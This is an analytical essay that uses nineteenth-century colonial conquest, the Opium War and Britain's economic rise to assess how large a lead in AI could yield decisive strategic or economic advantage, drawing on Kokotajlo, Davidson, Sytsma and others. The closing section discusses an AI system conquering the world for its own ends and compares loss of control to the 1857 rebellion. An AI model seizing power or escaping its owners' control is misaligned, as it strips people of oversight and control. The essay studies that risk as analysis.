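European expansion in Africa was much faster than average. European states controlled about a tenth of the continent in 1880 and about nine-tenths by 1914, so African land accounts for around 18 of the 49 percentage points added to Hoffman's count after 1800. Maps make the expansion look faster than it was, since governments often claimed territory years or decades before their officials could tax it. Morocco, for instance, became a French and Spanish protectorate in 1912, but fighting there continued into the 1930s.

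British territory grew modestly in the same decades in India, where Britain had already conquered most of the country. *The Measure of Imperialism*, a chapter of the economist J. A. Hobson's study of British expansion, reports that British India gained 104,993 square miles and 25.3 million people between 1871 and 1891. The added land was about an eighth of British India's earlier area, and much of it came from the annexation of Upper Burma in 1886. Hobson's figure excludes several frontier regions and dependent states for which he had no reliable statistics.

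### Which came first, the economic gap or conquest?

If economic strength alone led to conquest, Europeans would have taken the weakest economies first and annexed territory wherever the gap was wide. The dates do not follow this pattern. The table compares Britain's lead with what it or other European powers did at the time, using interpolated values for years between Bairoch's and Maddison's dates:

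| Event | Britain's lead in industrial output per head | Britain's lead in GDP per head |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest of Bengal, 1757–65 | about 1.5 over India | about 3 |
| British dominance in most of India, 1818 | about 3.5 over India | about 3 |
| China forced to open ports, 1842 | about 7 over China | about 4 |
| Beijing occupied, 1860 | 16 over China | 5–6 |
| Partition of Africa, 1880–1914 | no estimate | 6–8 over Africa |
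| China still independent, 1913 | 38 over China | 9 |

In India, conquest came before most of the industrial gap opened. By 1818 the East India Company had defeated its last major rival, the Maratha states, when cotton mills were still new and Britain's industrial lead was only a fraction of what it would be in 1860. The income gap, however, was already about 3 to 1 in 1750. The Company's ability to raise money and hire soldiers in India probably mattered more to the conquest than the output of British factories.

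In tropical Africa, conquest came decades after the economic gap opened, and disease explains much of the delay. Hoffman reports that about 97 per cent of the British troops sent to West Africa between 1823 and 1836 died or had to leave the army. By 1909–13 mortality was below 1 per cent. Once soldiers could survive, conquest was cheap, and French West Africa cost only 0.29 per cent of France's annual budget.

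The wars between Britain and Asante followed this timing. In 1824 an Asante army defeated a British-led force and killed the British governor, Charles MacCarthy. A British expedition withdrew in 1864 after disease killed many of its men. In 1874 a British army burned the Asante capital, Kumasi, and left before the rains. A British force occupied the city without a battle in 1896, and Britain annexed Asante in 1901. British industrial output per head rose about fourfold between the first war and the annexation, but the army's medicine, transport and rifles also changed.

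China had a wide economic gap with Britain but was never a colony. Hoffman treats the trade concessions that Europeans and Americans forced on China and Japan as another result of the same military lead. Even if a state could resist enough to make conquest too expensive, its opponents could threaten it into signing treaties. Britain had little reason to govern 400 million people when the Qing government would open ports and pay indemnities itself. The great powers also didn't want one another to take the whole country.

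China lost land at its edges. Britain took Hong Kong in 1842, Russia gained about a million square kilometres north and east of Manchuria in 1858–60, and Japan took Taiwan in 1895. Turchin therefore describes states that escaped colonisation, such as China, as not truly independent. A measure based only on annexed land would show Britain as having almost no power over Qing China.

Afghanistan had no comparable economy but also stayed outside European rule. Hoffman attributes this to the difficulty of supplying an army there and to guerrilla warfare, which led the British to decide they could not hold the country.

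### What contemporaries believed before and after 1839

Before the First Opium War, the Qing last fought a European state in 1685–86, when they won a border conflict with Russia. European and Chinese forces did not fight on a large scale for the next 153 years. A gap that doubles every 60 years grows almost sixfold in that time.

The Ottomans learned about the gap in smaller steps. They fought Russia in wars that began in 1735, 1768, 1787, 1806, 1828, 1853 and 1877, an average of 24 years apart. The same doubling time gives an increase of only about a third between one war and the next. Several defeats led to reforms, but these did not prevent the next defeat.

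Some British observers had correctly judged that China was weak at sea. George Macartney, who led an embassy to China in 1793, thought that a few British frigates could destroy Chinese coastal shipping within weeks. But Britons also underestimated the effort needed to win a war. In the mid-1830s the merchant Hugh Hamilton Lindsay advised the foreign secretary that about a dozen ships and 3,000 men could force the Qing to change their trade policy. By 1842 the British had used some 19,000 men, and the emperor agreed to terms only after they had blocked the Grand Canal and threatened Nanjing.

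Lin Zexu, the official the emperor sent to Canton to stop the opium trade, collected foreign newspapers and had parts of them translated. Yet in 1839 he told the emperor that British warships drew too much water to be useful close to shore, and that British soldiers' tightly wrapped legs made them clumsy on land. His point about warships was reasonable for the large sailing ships he knew, but not for the East India Company's shallow-draft iron steamer *Nemesis*, which reached China in late 1840 and could tow other ships up rivers.

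False reports kept the emperor from learning the size of the gap even after the fighting began. In May 1841 the Qing commanders at Canton paid six million dollars to stop a British attack on the city. They told the court that the money was for merchants' debts and that the British had asked only to resume trade. That summer the emperor ordered provinces to send troops home to save money, and in August a British fleet took the port of Xiamen. In 1842 he was still asking officials to find out where Britain was and whether a land route connected it to Xinjiang, in the far west of his empire.

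Lin changed his mind during the war. In a private letter of 1842, he wrote that British guns outranged Chinese ones and fired without pause, and he asked his friend to keep this view private. Another scholar, Wei Yuan, published a large work on foreign countries soon after the war and urged China to learn the foreigners' techniques in order to resist them. Yet the Qing did not build large modern arsenals until the 1860s, after a second defeat by Britain and a long civil war. A few officials recognized the gap in about three years, but the government took more than twenty to respond on a large scale.

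The Ottomans made a similar discovery at sea in 1853, when a Russian fleet destroyed one of their squadrons at Sinope with explosive shells. The French navy had begun to adopt such shells in 1827. Hoffman treats Sinope as an example of what could happen to a navy that lagged behind, in this case by about a quarter of a century.

### Sudden for whom?

At its fastest, the ratio of British to Chinese industrial output per head grew by about 3 per cent a year on average, too little to notice from one year to the next. The income ratio grew by only about 1 per cent a year. Over a generation of 25 years, the industrial ratio roughly doubled and the income ratio rose by a quarter to a third.

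During the reign of the Daoguang emperor, from 1820 to 1850, Britain's income per head rose from 3.4 to 5.0 times China's, and its industrial output per head rose from about 3.6 to about 10 times China's. Most of the military gap already existed when he came to the throne, but he did not have to deal with its consequences until 1839.

Lobengula, king of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe, saw a faster change. When his reign began in 1870, no European state ruled his territory. In 1888 he granted a mining concession in return for payments that included 1,000 breech-loading rifles, which should have closed much of the gap in small arms. Five years later, according to Hoffman, 700 Europeans with machine guns defeated 5,000 Ndebele warriors armed with rifles. The Ndebele suffered more than 30 times as many casualties as the Europeans, and their kingdom became part of the British South Africa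 Company's territory.

European governments rarely surprised one another in this way, because they watched their rivals' weapons closely and copied them within a few years. France began to build armoured warships in 1858. The British navy received 6 proposals for armouring ships in 1857, 21 in 1858, and more than 590 over the next four and a half years. Britain had its own armoured warship at sea by 1861.

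Japan's government learned from China's defeat before it fought a Western power itself. In 1825 it ordered coastal officials to drive off foreign ships by force. It withdrew the order in 1842, after Dutch and Chinese traders at Nagasaki brought news of China's war with Britain, and told officials to give foreign ships food, water and fuel and send them away.

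## What the figures imply about a lead in AI

Writers on AI use the nineteenth-century record to estimate how large a lead would give a country or company a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for the ability to dominate the whole world. A government could have this advantage and never use it. Dominating the whole world would also take much more power than colonial conquest did. Britain could defeat China in 1842, but it could not have defeated France, Russia and Prussia together.

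### Thirty years ahead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years one state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He was answering people who expected AI to spread gradually among many competitors, as industry did, so that nobody would get far enough ahead to dominate. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had said that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted this for the sake of argument and divided 30 years by 10 and by 100, which gives a sufficient lead of 0.3 to 3 years. He put the chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

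His examples are mostly naval and aerial. He writes that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860 because one iron-hulled steamship could defeat all the older ships together. The American Civil War offers some support. In March 1862 the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two large wooden warships in an afternoon and took little damage. The next day the Union ironclad *Monitor* fought it to a draw.

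Land armies are a harder test. According to figures in Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, Germany had about 694,000 soldiers and sailors in 1910, while the eight leading powers of 1880, including Germany, had about 2.7 million. The force of 1910 would have been outnumbered 3.9 to 1, so its men would have had to be 3.9 times as effective to compensate under Lanchester's linear law and 15 times under the square law. The lag formula gives a 30-year lead of about 1.6 to 1 in infantry weapons and 2.6 to 4.4 to 1 in artillery. Even comparing the magazine rifle with the single-shot breech-loader gives only 3.4 to 1. Germany would have had roughly even odds under the linear law and poor odds under the square law.

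This comparison uses peacetime strengths and an index that ignores training and supply. The eight powers also probably would not have fought together. Kokotajlo's claim is therefore possible for 1880 to 1910, but the weapons data do not make it obvious, and he bases most of his confidence on ships and aircraft, which cannot occupy territory.

### Does a faster world need a shorter lead?

The lag formula supports the step from 30 years to 3 only if the weapons in soldiers' hands improve ten times as fast. If artillery had improved at ten times the upper estimate, or about 64 per cent a year, a 3-year lead would have given the same 4.4 to 1 ratio as a 30-year lead. Faster invention does not guarantee that weapons in use will improve as quickly, because factories still have to build the new designs.

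An army that replaces a tenth of its equipment each year can replace all of it three times during a 30-year lead. If only invention speeds up, by a factor of 100, the lead shrinks to 0.3 years and the army can replace 3 per cent. Production would also have to run about 33 times as fast for the army to re-equip completely before the lead ran out.

The same delay occurred with nuclear weapons. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but two years after the first test it had just 13 of them. Kokotajlo uses the case to show that secrets can last, since even with spies inside the American project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. The case also shows that a country can have a monopoly on the most powerful weapon and still have too few to dominate the world.

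For AI, the slow part may be the hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Tobias Sytsma, 2026) gives construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. If building became ten times as fast, a chip factory would still take 3 to 8 months, so a lead of 0.3 years might run out before the first factory opened. Software can spread faster, because a program can run on a million existing machines soon after it is written. A short lead would therefore matter most in cyberattacks and in the control of weapons an army already owns.

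### Kokotajlo's mistake

Kokotajlo later recommended against including his essay in a collection of the year's best posts. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote in early 2021 that he had made a "big mistake" by confusing a lead measured in ideas that rivals lack with one measured in the time rivals need to catch up.

In an invented example, the world finds 100 useful ideas a year and the leading project keeps 300 to itself, which puts its rivals three years behind. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the world finds 1,000 ideas a year and the rivals can match the 300 in under four months. By Kokotajlo's reckoning, the leader needed a 30-year lead before the acceleration and needs a 3-year lead after it, and both amount to 3,000 ideas. The leader is no nearer to dominance, because its actual lead and the lead it needs have both shrunk tenfold.

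The result is different if the leader makes most of its own progress. In Kokotajlo's model, if every project keeps all its discoveries secret, a project's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays fixed, like the gap between two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. A three-year lead would then become sufficient once progress was ten times as fast. But if a project makes only 10 per cent of its advances itself and takes 90 per cent from public research, its lead in time shrinks sharply. The result therefore depends heavily on how secret AI research becomes.

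Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough and that leads of this length were fairly common. He gave up the claim that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for several years while everyone accelerated, though he thought a company with 30 per cent of the important research at the start might still do so. By his account, Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could.

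Britain tried to keep its early industrial methods secret. It banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but workers and smuggled designs reached Belgium, France and the United States. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single AI project would leak much less than a whole economy. This seems right for research methods but less so for products, because a company has to show them to customers to sell them.

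### Conquest with a small lead

In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo used a different set of cases: the conquistadors Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 with one or two thousand men. All three had better weapons than their opponents, but the gap was small by the standards of 1900. Kokotajlo concluded that a small group with somewhat better technology and more skill in diplomacy and strategy can sometimes take over a large region within a few years.

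If so, the lag formula sets no minimum. A ratio of 2 to 1 in weapons could be enough for an attacker that divided its enemies, and an AI system might gain allies by persuasion without superior weapons.

The usual objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and probably killed many people in the Inca Empire before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that Afonso succeeded where local people had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. But Afonso took ports and did not conquer the large inland states, and most Europeans in Asia were still confined to coastal positions two centuries later. Local politics mattered at least as much as weapons. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans fought beside Cortés, and the Inca had just fought a civil war.

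The three cases are also the famous successes, so they show that conquest with a small lead is possible but not how often it works. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived the journey overland to Mexico.

### Britain's share of world output

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could come to make up most of the world economy without war. He wrote the essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, he writes. A similar rise would take the United States from about 25 per cent today to about 70 per cent.

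An eightfold increase makes sense if it applies to the ratio between one country's output and the rest of the world's. It cannot apply to a share of 25 per cent, since that would give 200 per cent. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's. Eight times that ratio is 2.67, which corresponds to 73 per cent of world output.

Davidson's eightfold rise runs from 1500 to 1900, so it includes more than two centuries before industrialisation. On Maddison's figures, Britain's share of world output rose from 1.1 per cent in 1500 to 2.9 per cent in 1700. It was 9.0 per cent in 1870, about 9.4 in 1900 and 8.2 in 1913. Maddison has no figure for 1750, but assuming steady growth between his estimates for 1700 and 1820 gives about 3.7 per cent. The table applies the growth in Britain's output relative to the rest of the world to the United States, from two starting points.

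| Period | Britain's share, start to end | Rise relative to the rest of the world | US share, starting from 25% | US share, starting from 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1900 | 1.1% to 9.4% | 9.0 times | 75% | 61% |
| 1700–1870 | 2.9% to 9.0% | 3.3 times | 53% | 37% |
| 1700–1900 | 2.9% to 9.4% | 3.5 times | 54% | 38% |
| 1750–1870 | 3.7% to 9.0% | 2.6 times | 46% | 31% |
| 1750–1900 | 3.7% to 9.4% | 2.7 times | 47% | 32% |

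The United States has about 25 per cent of world output at market exchange rates but only about 15 per cent at purchasing power parity. Maddison's British figures use purchasing power parity, so the last column compares the two countries on the same basis. Market exchange rates may still better indicate what a country can buy abroad, including chips.

The choice of dates matters because Davidson's argument needs a country to pass 50 per cent of world output. A country that starts at 25 per cent has to triple its output relative to the rest of the world to get there. Britain tripled its relative output between 1700 and 1870, but not between 1750 and 1900. If the starting share is 15 per cent, only the increase measured from 1500 is large enough.

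Manufacturing gives a much larger multiple. Britain's share of world manufacturing peaked at 22.9 per cent in 1880. If a country with a 25 per cent share grew as much relative to the rest of the world as Britain did from 1750 to 1880, its share would reach 84 per cent. But most of an economy in 1880 was farming and services, so an AI lead would have to reach the equivalent sectors today to raise total output as much.

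Published estimates of AI's effect on GDP are far below a tripling. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, asks whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence and lists forecasts of extra GDP ranging from about 1 to 45 per cent, mostly over ten years. If the United States gained 45 per cent and other countries gained nothing, its share of world GDP would rise from 25 to about 33 per cent. With Goldman Sachs's estimate of 7 per cent, it would rise to 26 per cent.

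These forecasts assume that AI replaces only part of human work. The Council leaves artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do every intellectual task people do, largely outside its analysis. It cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that AI able to do all human work would raise economic growth to 45 per cent a year. If one country grew at that rate while the others grew at 3 per cent, it would triple its output relative to theirs in a little over three years. Davidson's argument therefore depends much more on whether AGI arrives, and on who has it first, than on Britain's record.

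### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson's 50 per cent threshold comes from a formula for growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is initial output, *t* is time in years and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Davidson thinks AGI could produce this pattern because output could pay for more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output.

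Suppose one bloc makes 60 units and the rest of the world 40, with *k* set so that the bloc at first grows by 3 per cent a year and the rest by 2. After 20 years they make 150 and 67 units, and the bloc's share is 69 per cent. After 30 years they make 600 and 100, and the share is 86 per cent, rising to 98 per cent after 33 years. The formula gives infinite output a few months later, so it can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth.

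A country with less than half of world output would lose this race if the others traded with one another and so grew as one economy. Davidson therefore requires the leader, alone or with allies, to start with more than half. He writes that the United States and its allies already have that much.

The nineteenth century did not follow this formula. In 1700 India and China each had about eight times Britain's output, yet Britain grew faster. Western Europe and its offshoots, mainly the United States, did later pass the threshold. On Maddison's figures, their share of world output rose from 25 per cent in 1820 to 54 per cent in 1913 and 57 per cent in 1950, then fell to 39 per cent by 2008. They had not tried to exclude everyone else, had fought two world wars largely against each other, and had sold machinery to the countries that later caught up. Davidson would expect this, since he applies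 his formula only after AGI. He also says that most economists doubt AGI would speed up growth so much.

Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson considers a case in which a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader's share of total output would not change, so it could still outgrow the others if it accepted the loss. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely.

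Davidson also considers whether a winning bloc would split. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25, and people who foresee this may refuse to begin. He answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns. Davidson thinks the most important of these is energy in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth. European claims in the Americas and Siberia are only a partial precedent, because people already lived there and several powers claimed parts of the land. Davidson does not know whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of the new resources.

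Davidson thinks a single company could outgrow the world, but that this is unlikely. The company might have a monopoly on the best AI for some months and own $1 trillion of factories and robots, against a world total of about $400 trillion. Its capital would have to double every month for nine months to reach $512 trillion. He estimates a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, though he later added that rapid improvement in AI software could shorten it.

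### Copying across borders and within them

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection to his own argument, because followers can copy technologies that the leader has to discover. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly for this reason. Rivals can train their own systems on the answers of a model that a company sells, and they can take apart any robot or chip they buy.

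Copying may be harder to prevent because, although AI could supply thinking, most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. The most profitable use of American AI might be to guide workers building robots in German factories. Those robots could then build more robots there. American companies might own them and take the profits, much as European investors owned railways and plantations in colonies, but Germany could tax and inspect the robots.

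Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion, and he is unsure whether anyone would make that effort. It would most likely come from a coalition that extends today's export controls on AI chips, or from a small group that seizes power and has AI run the government and economy. Kokotajlo has objected that copying would not keep pace. If AI sped up progress a hundredfold in one country, engineers elsewhere who took its products apart would still work at human speed. Davidson replies that the followers would have their own AI, perhaps a few months behind, to help them copy. The two disagree mainly about how good the followers' AI would be.

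In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the states that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, whether or not they invented it. Britain had many mechanics who could install and repair machines in ordinary workshops. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain with the help of many mechanical engineers who spread machine production across many industries.

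Ding's argument weakens the case for treating a lead in the best AI model as a lead in power. A laboratory that keeps its system secret, as Kokotajlo's leading project does, also keeps it out of the factories, hospitals and government offices where it would generate income. The laboratory would lose less income this way if the AI could design and run new factories itself. Ding's cases all involve technologies that needed skilled people, so they are weak evidence about an AI that could do the skilled work.

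### A hundredfold income gap

In a RAND report published on 23 February 2026, Sytsma looks for the conditions in which an early lead in AGI grows without limit. He calls the result a decisive economic advantage, in which the leader's income pulls so far ahead that no policy available to the follower can restore the balance.

The model has two economic blocs and follows the gaps between them in the quality of AI, in how widely they use it and in computing hardware. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has faded, the first two gaps change as follows:

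- change in quality gap = λₓ × quality gap + β × use gap
- change in use gap = ρ × quality gap + λ_z × use gap

The λ terms are usually negative, because rivals copy and catch up. β measures how much wider use improves the AI, and ρ how much better AI widens its use. Each gap widens the other, and both grow without limit if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. If both λ terms are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.1, the gaps eventually shrink by about 10 per cent a year. If β and ρ are 0.9, the gaps grow explosively, even though the AI's ability to improve itself is the same in both cases.

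Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values and counted the runs in which the leader's income per head reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. He grouped them by the length of the leader's head start and by how quickly investment responds to new technology. These are the percentages of runs that reached the hundredfold gap:

| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
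| 3 months | 45.8 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | 56.6 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | 62.0 | 58.4 |

These percentages depend heavily on the range that Sytsma chose for λₓ, −0.30 to 0.50, so they are not probabilities that the gap will happen. A positive λₓ means that better AI speeds up its own improvement faster than rivals can copy it. Because he drew values evenly from the range, λₓ was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, or about 2,500. About 78 per cent of these (1,942) reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent (82) of the other 1,500 or so.

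The upper limit of 0.50 comes from estimates of how much automated research could speed up software, scaled down by assuming that half of software progress matters for quality and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains after others copy it. No historical data support a positive value. Sytsma also notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, some of the runs in which the gap grows without limit would instead settle at a large but finite gap. Japan after 1868 and China after 1978 both grew fast by adopting methods that richer countries had developed.

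He chose 100 as a clear marker of an extreme gap, and says 80 or 120 would serve as well. If the two populations were equal and the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its yearly hardware budget would equal ten years of the follower's entire output.

A hundredfold gap would be far larger than any between the main rivals of the nineteenth century. On Maddison's figures, Britain's income per head was 8.9 times China's in 1913, and the ratio between the richest and poorest countries was more than 30 in 1950. Ratios above 100 exist today, for example between Singapore and Burundi, but these countries are not rivals. A ratio that grows from 1 to 100 in 20 years doubles every three years. Britain's lead over China doubled every 56 years between 1820 and 1913, so Sytsma's gap would open about 19 times as fast, within Christiano's range of 10 to 100.

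Britain defeated China with an income lead of only about 4 to 1. Sytsma tests what a follower can do once the leader is 5 times as rich, a similar lead. Strong restrictions on the leader's research, chips and investment prevent the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases if the leader's AI does not speed up its own improvement, but in only 12 per cent if it does.

Sytsma warns in a summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that the model measures income, not military power, and leaves out allies and other countries. These omissions matter for any conclusion about domination, since Japan defeated both China and Russia with a smaller economy than either.

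### Nuclear weapons and rival leaders

A state with nuclear weapons could destroy its attacker's capital today even after losing a war in its own territory, which no Asian or African state could do in the nineteenth century. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to end this protection. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of an opponent's submarines, mobile launchers and silos at almost the same moment, and intercept the missiles fired from any that survived. Defenders would also use AI to hide their launchers better.

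In colonial wars, a ratio of 10 to 1 in killing power usually meant victory. Against a defender with nuclear weapons, even a very large average advantage may not be enough, because a few surviving weapons can cause unacceptable losses. An attacker with an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each of 12 submarines would find all 12 only 28 per cent of the time. A missile defence that stops 95 of 100 warheads still lets five through.

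Davidson's economic route avoids the problem because the leader trades, grows and claims unused resources without attacking anyone. A government would find it hard to threaten nuclear war over another country's growth rate. But Davidson explicitly sets aside whether others would use force to stop the leader. A nuclear state that expected to become helpless might act while its threats still worked. Britain's rivals did not have that option in 1800, because none of them could have destroyed British industry without unacceptable losses.

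Nuclear deterrence would also limit the power that comes with economic dominance. A state with 1 per cent of world output and a secure nuclear force could still refuse the leader's orders and hold its own territory, though it might have no influence elsewhere. By Bostrom's definition, the leader would lack a decisive strategic advantage until it could overcome that deterrent.

Rivalry among the leading states also limited their power in the nineteenth century. European states could defeat most of Asia and Africa, but not each other without unacceptable losses, and their rivalry helped keep China and Siam independent. Kokotajlo accepts that the industrial powers kept one another in check. In AI, the United States and China each have several companies near the frontier. But this kind of competition may protect other countries less than it seems to, since the same European rivals divided nearly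 all of Africa among themselves without fighting a war against each other.

### How far behind the followers are

OpenAI showed the first of its models trained to reason at length, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Davidson thinks OpenAI helped its rivals just by publishing a graph of how o1's performance rose with computing time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

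A seven-month lead is 0.58 years, which falls inside Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3. If progress were 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, that lead would be equivalent to 58 years. If progress were ten times as fast, the lead would be equivalent to about 6 years, less than a fifth of what he thought necessary. These equivalents don't apply to the economy or to armies now, since neither has sped up that much. If progress does speed up and most of it remains public, the seven-month lead will also shrink.

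The gap in models may understate the gap in the resources needed to use them. The Council of Economic Advisers puts private investment in AI between 2013 and 2024 at more than $470 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the European Union. *Decisive Economic Advantage* makes a similar point about DeepSeek, whose efficient methods narrowed the gap in ability without giving China more data centres. In the comparison with 1860, a model's test scores are more like the design of a rifle, and data centres are more like the arsenals that made it.

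An AI model can also be copied faster than machines were. A spy who stole the plans of a steam engine in 1800 still needed iron, tools and mechanics to build it, while someone who steals an AI model's stored parameters needs only computers to run it. After such a theft, chip controls would matter more than secrecy, as long as the thief had too few computers to use the model widely.

### Weapons that can act for themselves

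Using the nineteenth-century figures to measure power assumes that the side that owned a weapon controlled it. Kokotajlo worried more that an AI system in the leading project would conquer the world for its own ends than that a government would use AI to do so. The system would then hold the technological lead, and its owner's share of world output or years of advantage would be a poor guide to who held power.

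The closest colonial parallel to losing control of AI is the rebellion of 1857, when much of the East India Company's Bengal army, whose soldiers were mostly Indian, turned against the British. Britain needed more than a year, troops from overseas and loyal Indian regiments to defeat the rebels. A comparison of British and Indian strength in 1856 would have counted those soldiers on the British side. Sytsma's model has the same weakness, because it leaves out loss of control and assumes that AGI works reliably.

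The risk could also make a lead smaller. A government that did not trust its most capable systems would keep them away from weapons and factories, as the British kept most artillery out of Indian hands after 1857. A rival with weaker AI that it trusted more might then put more AI to use.
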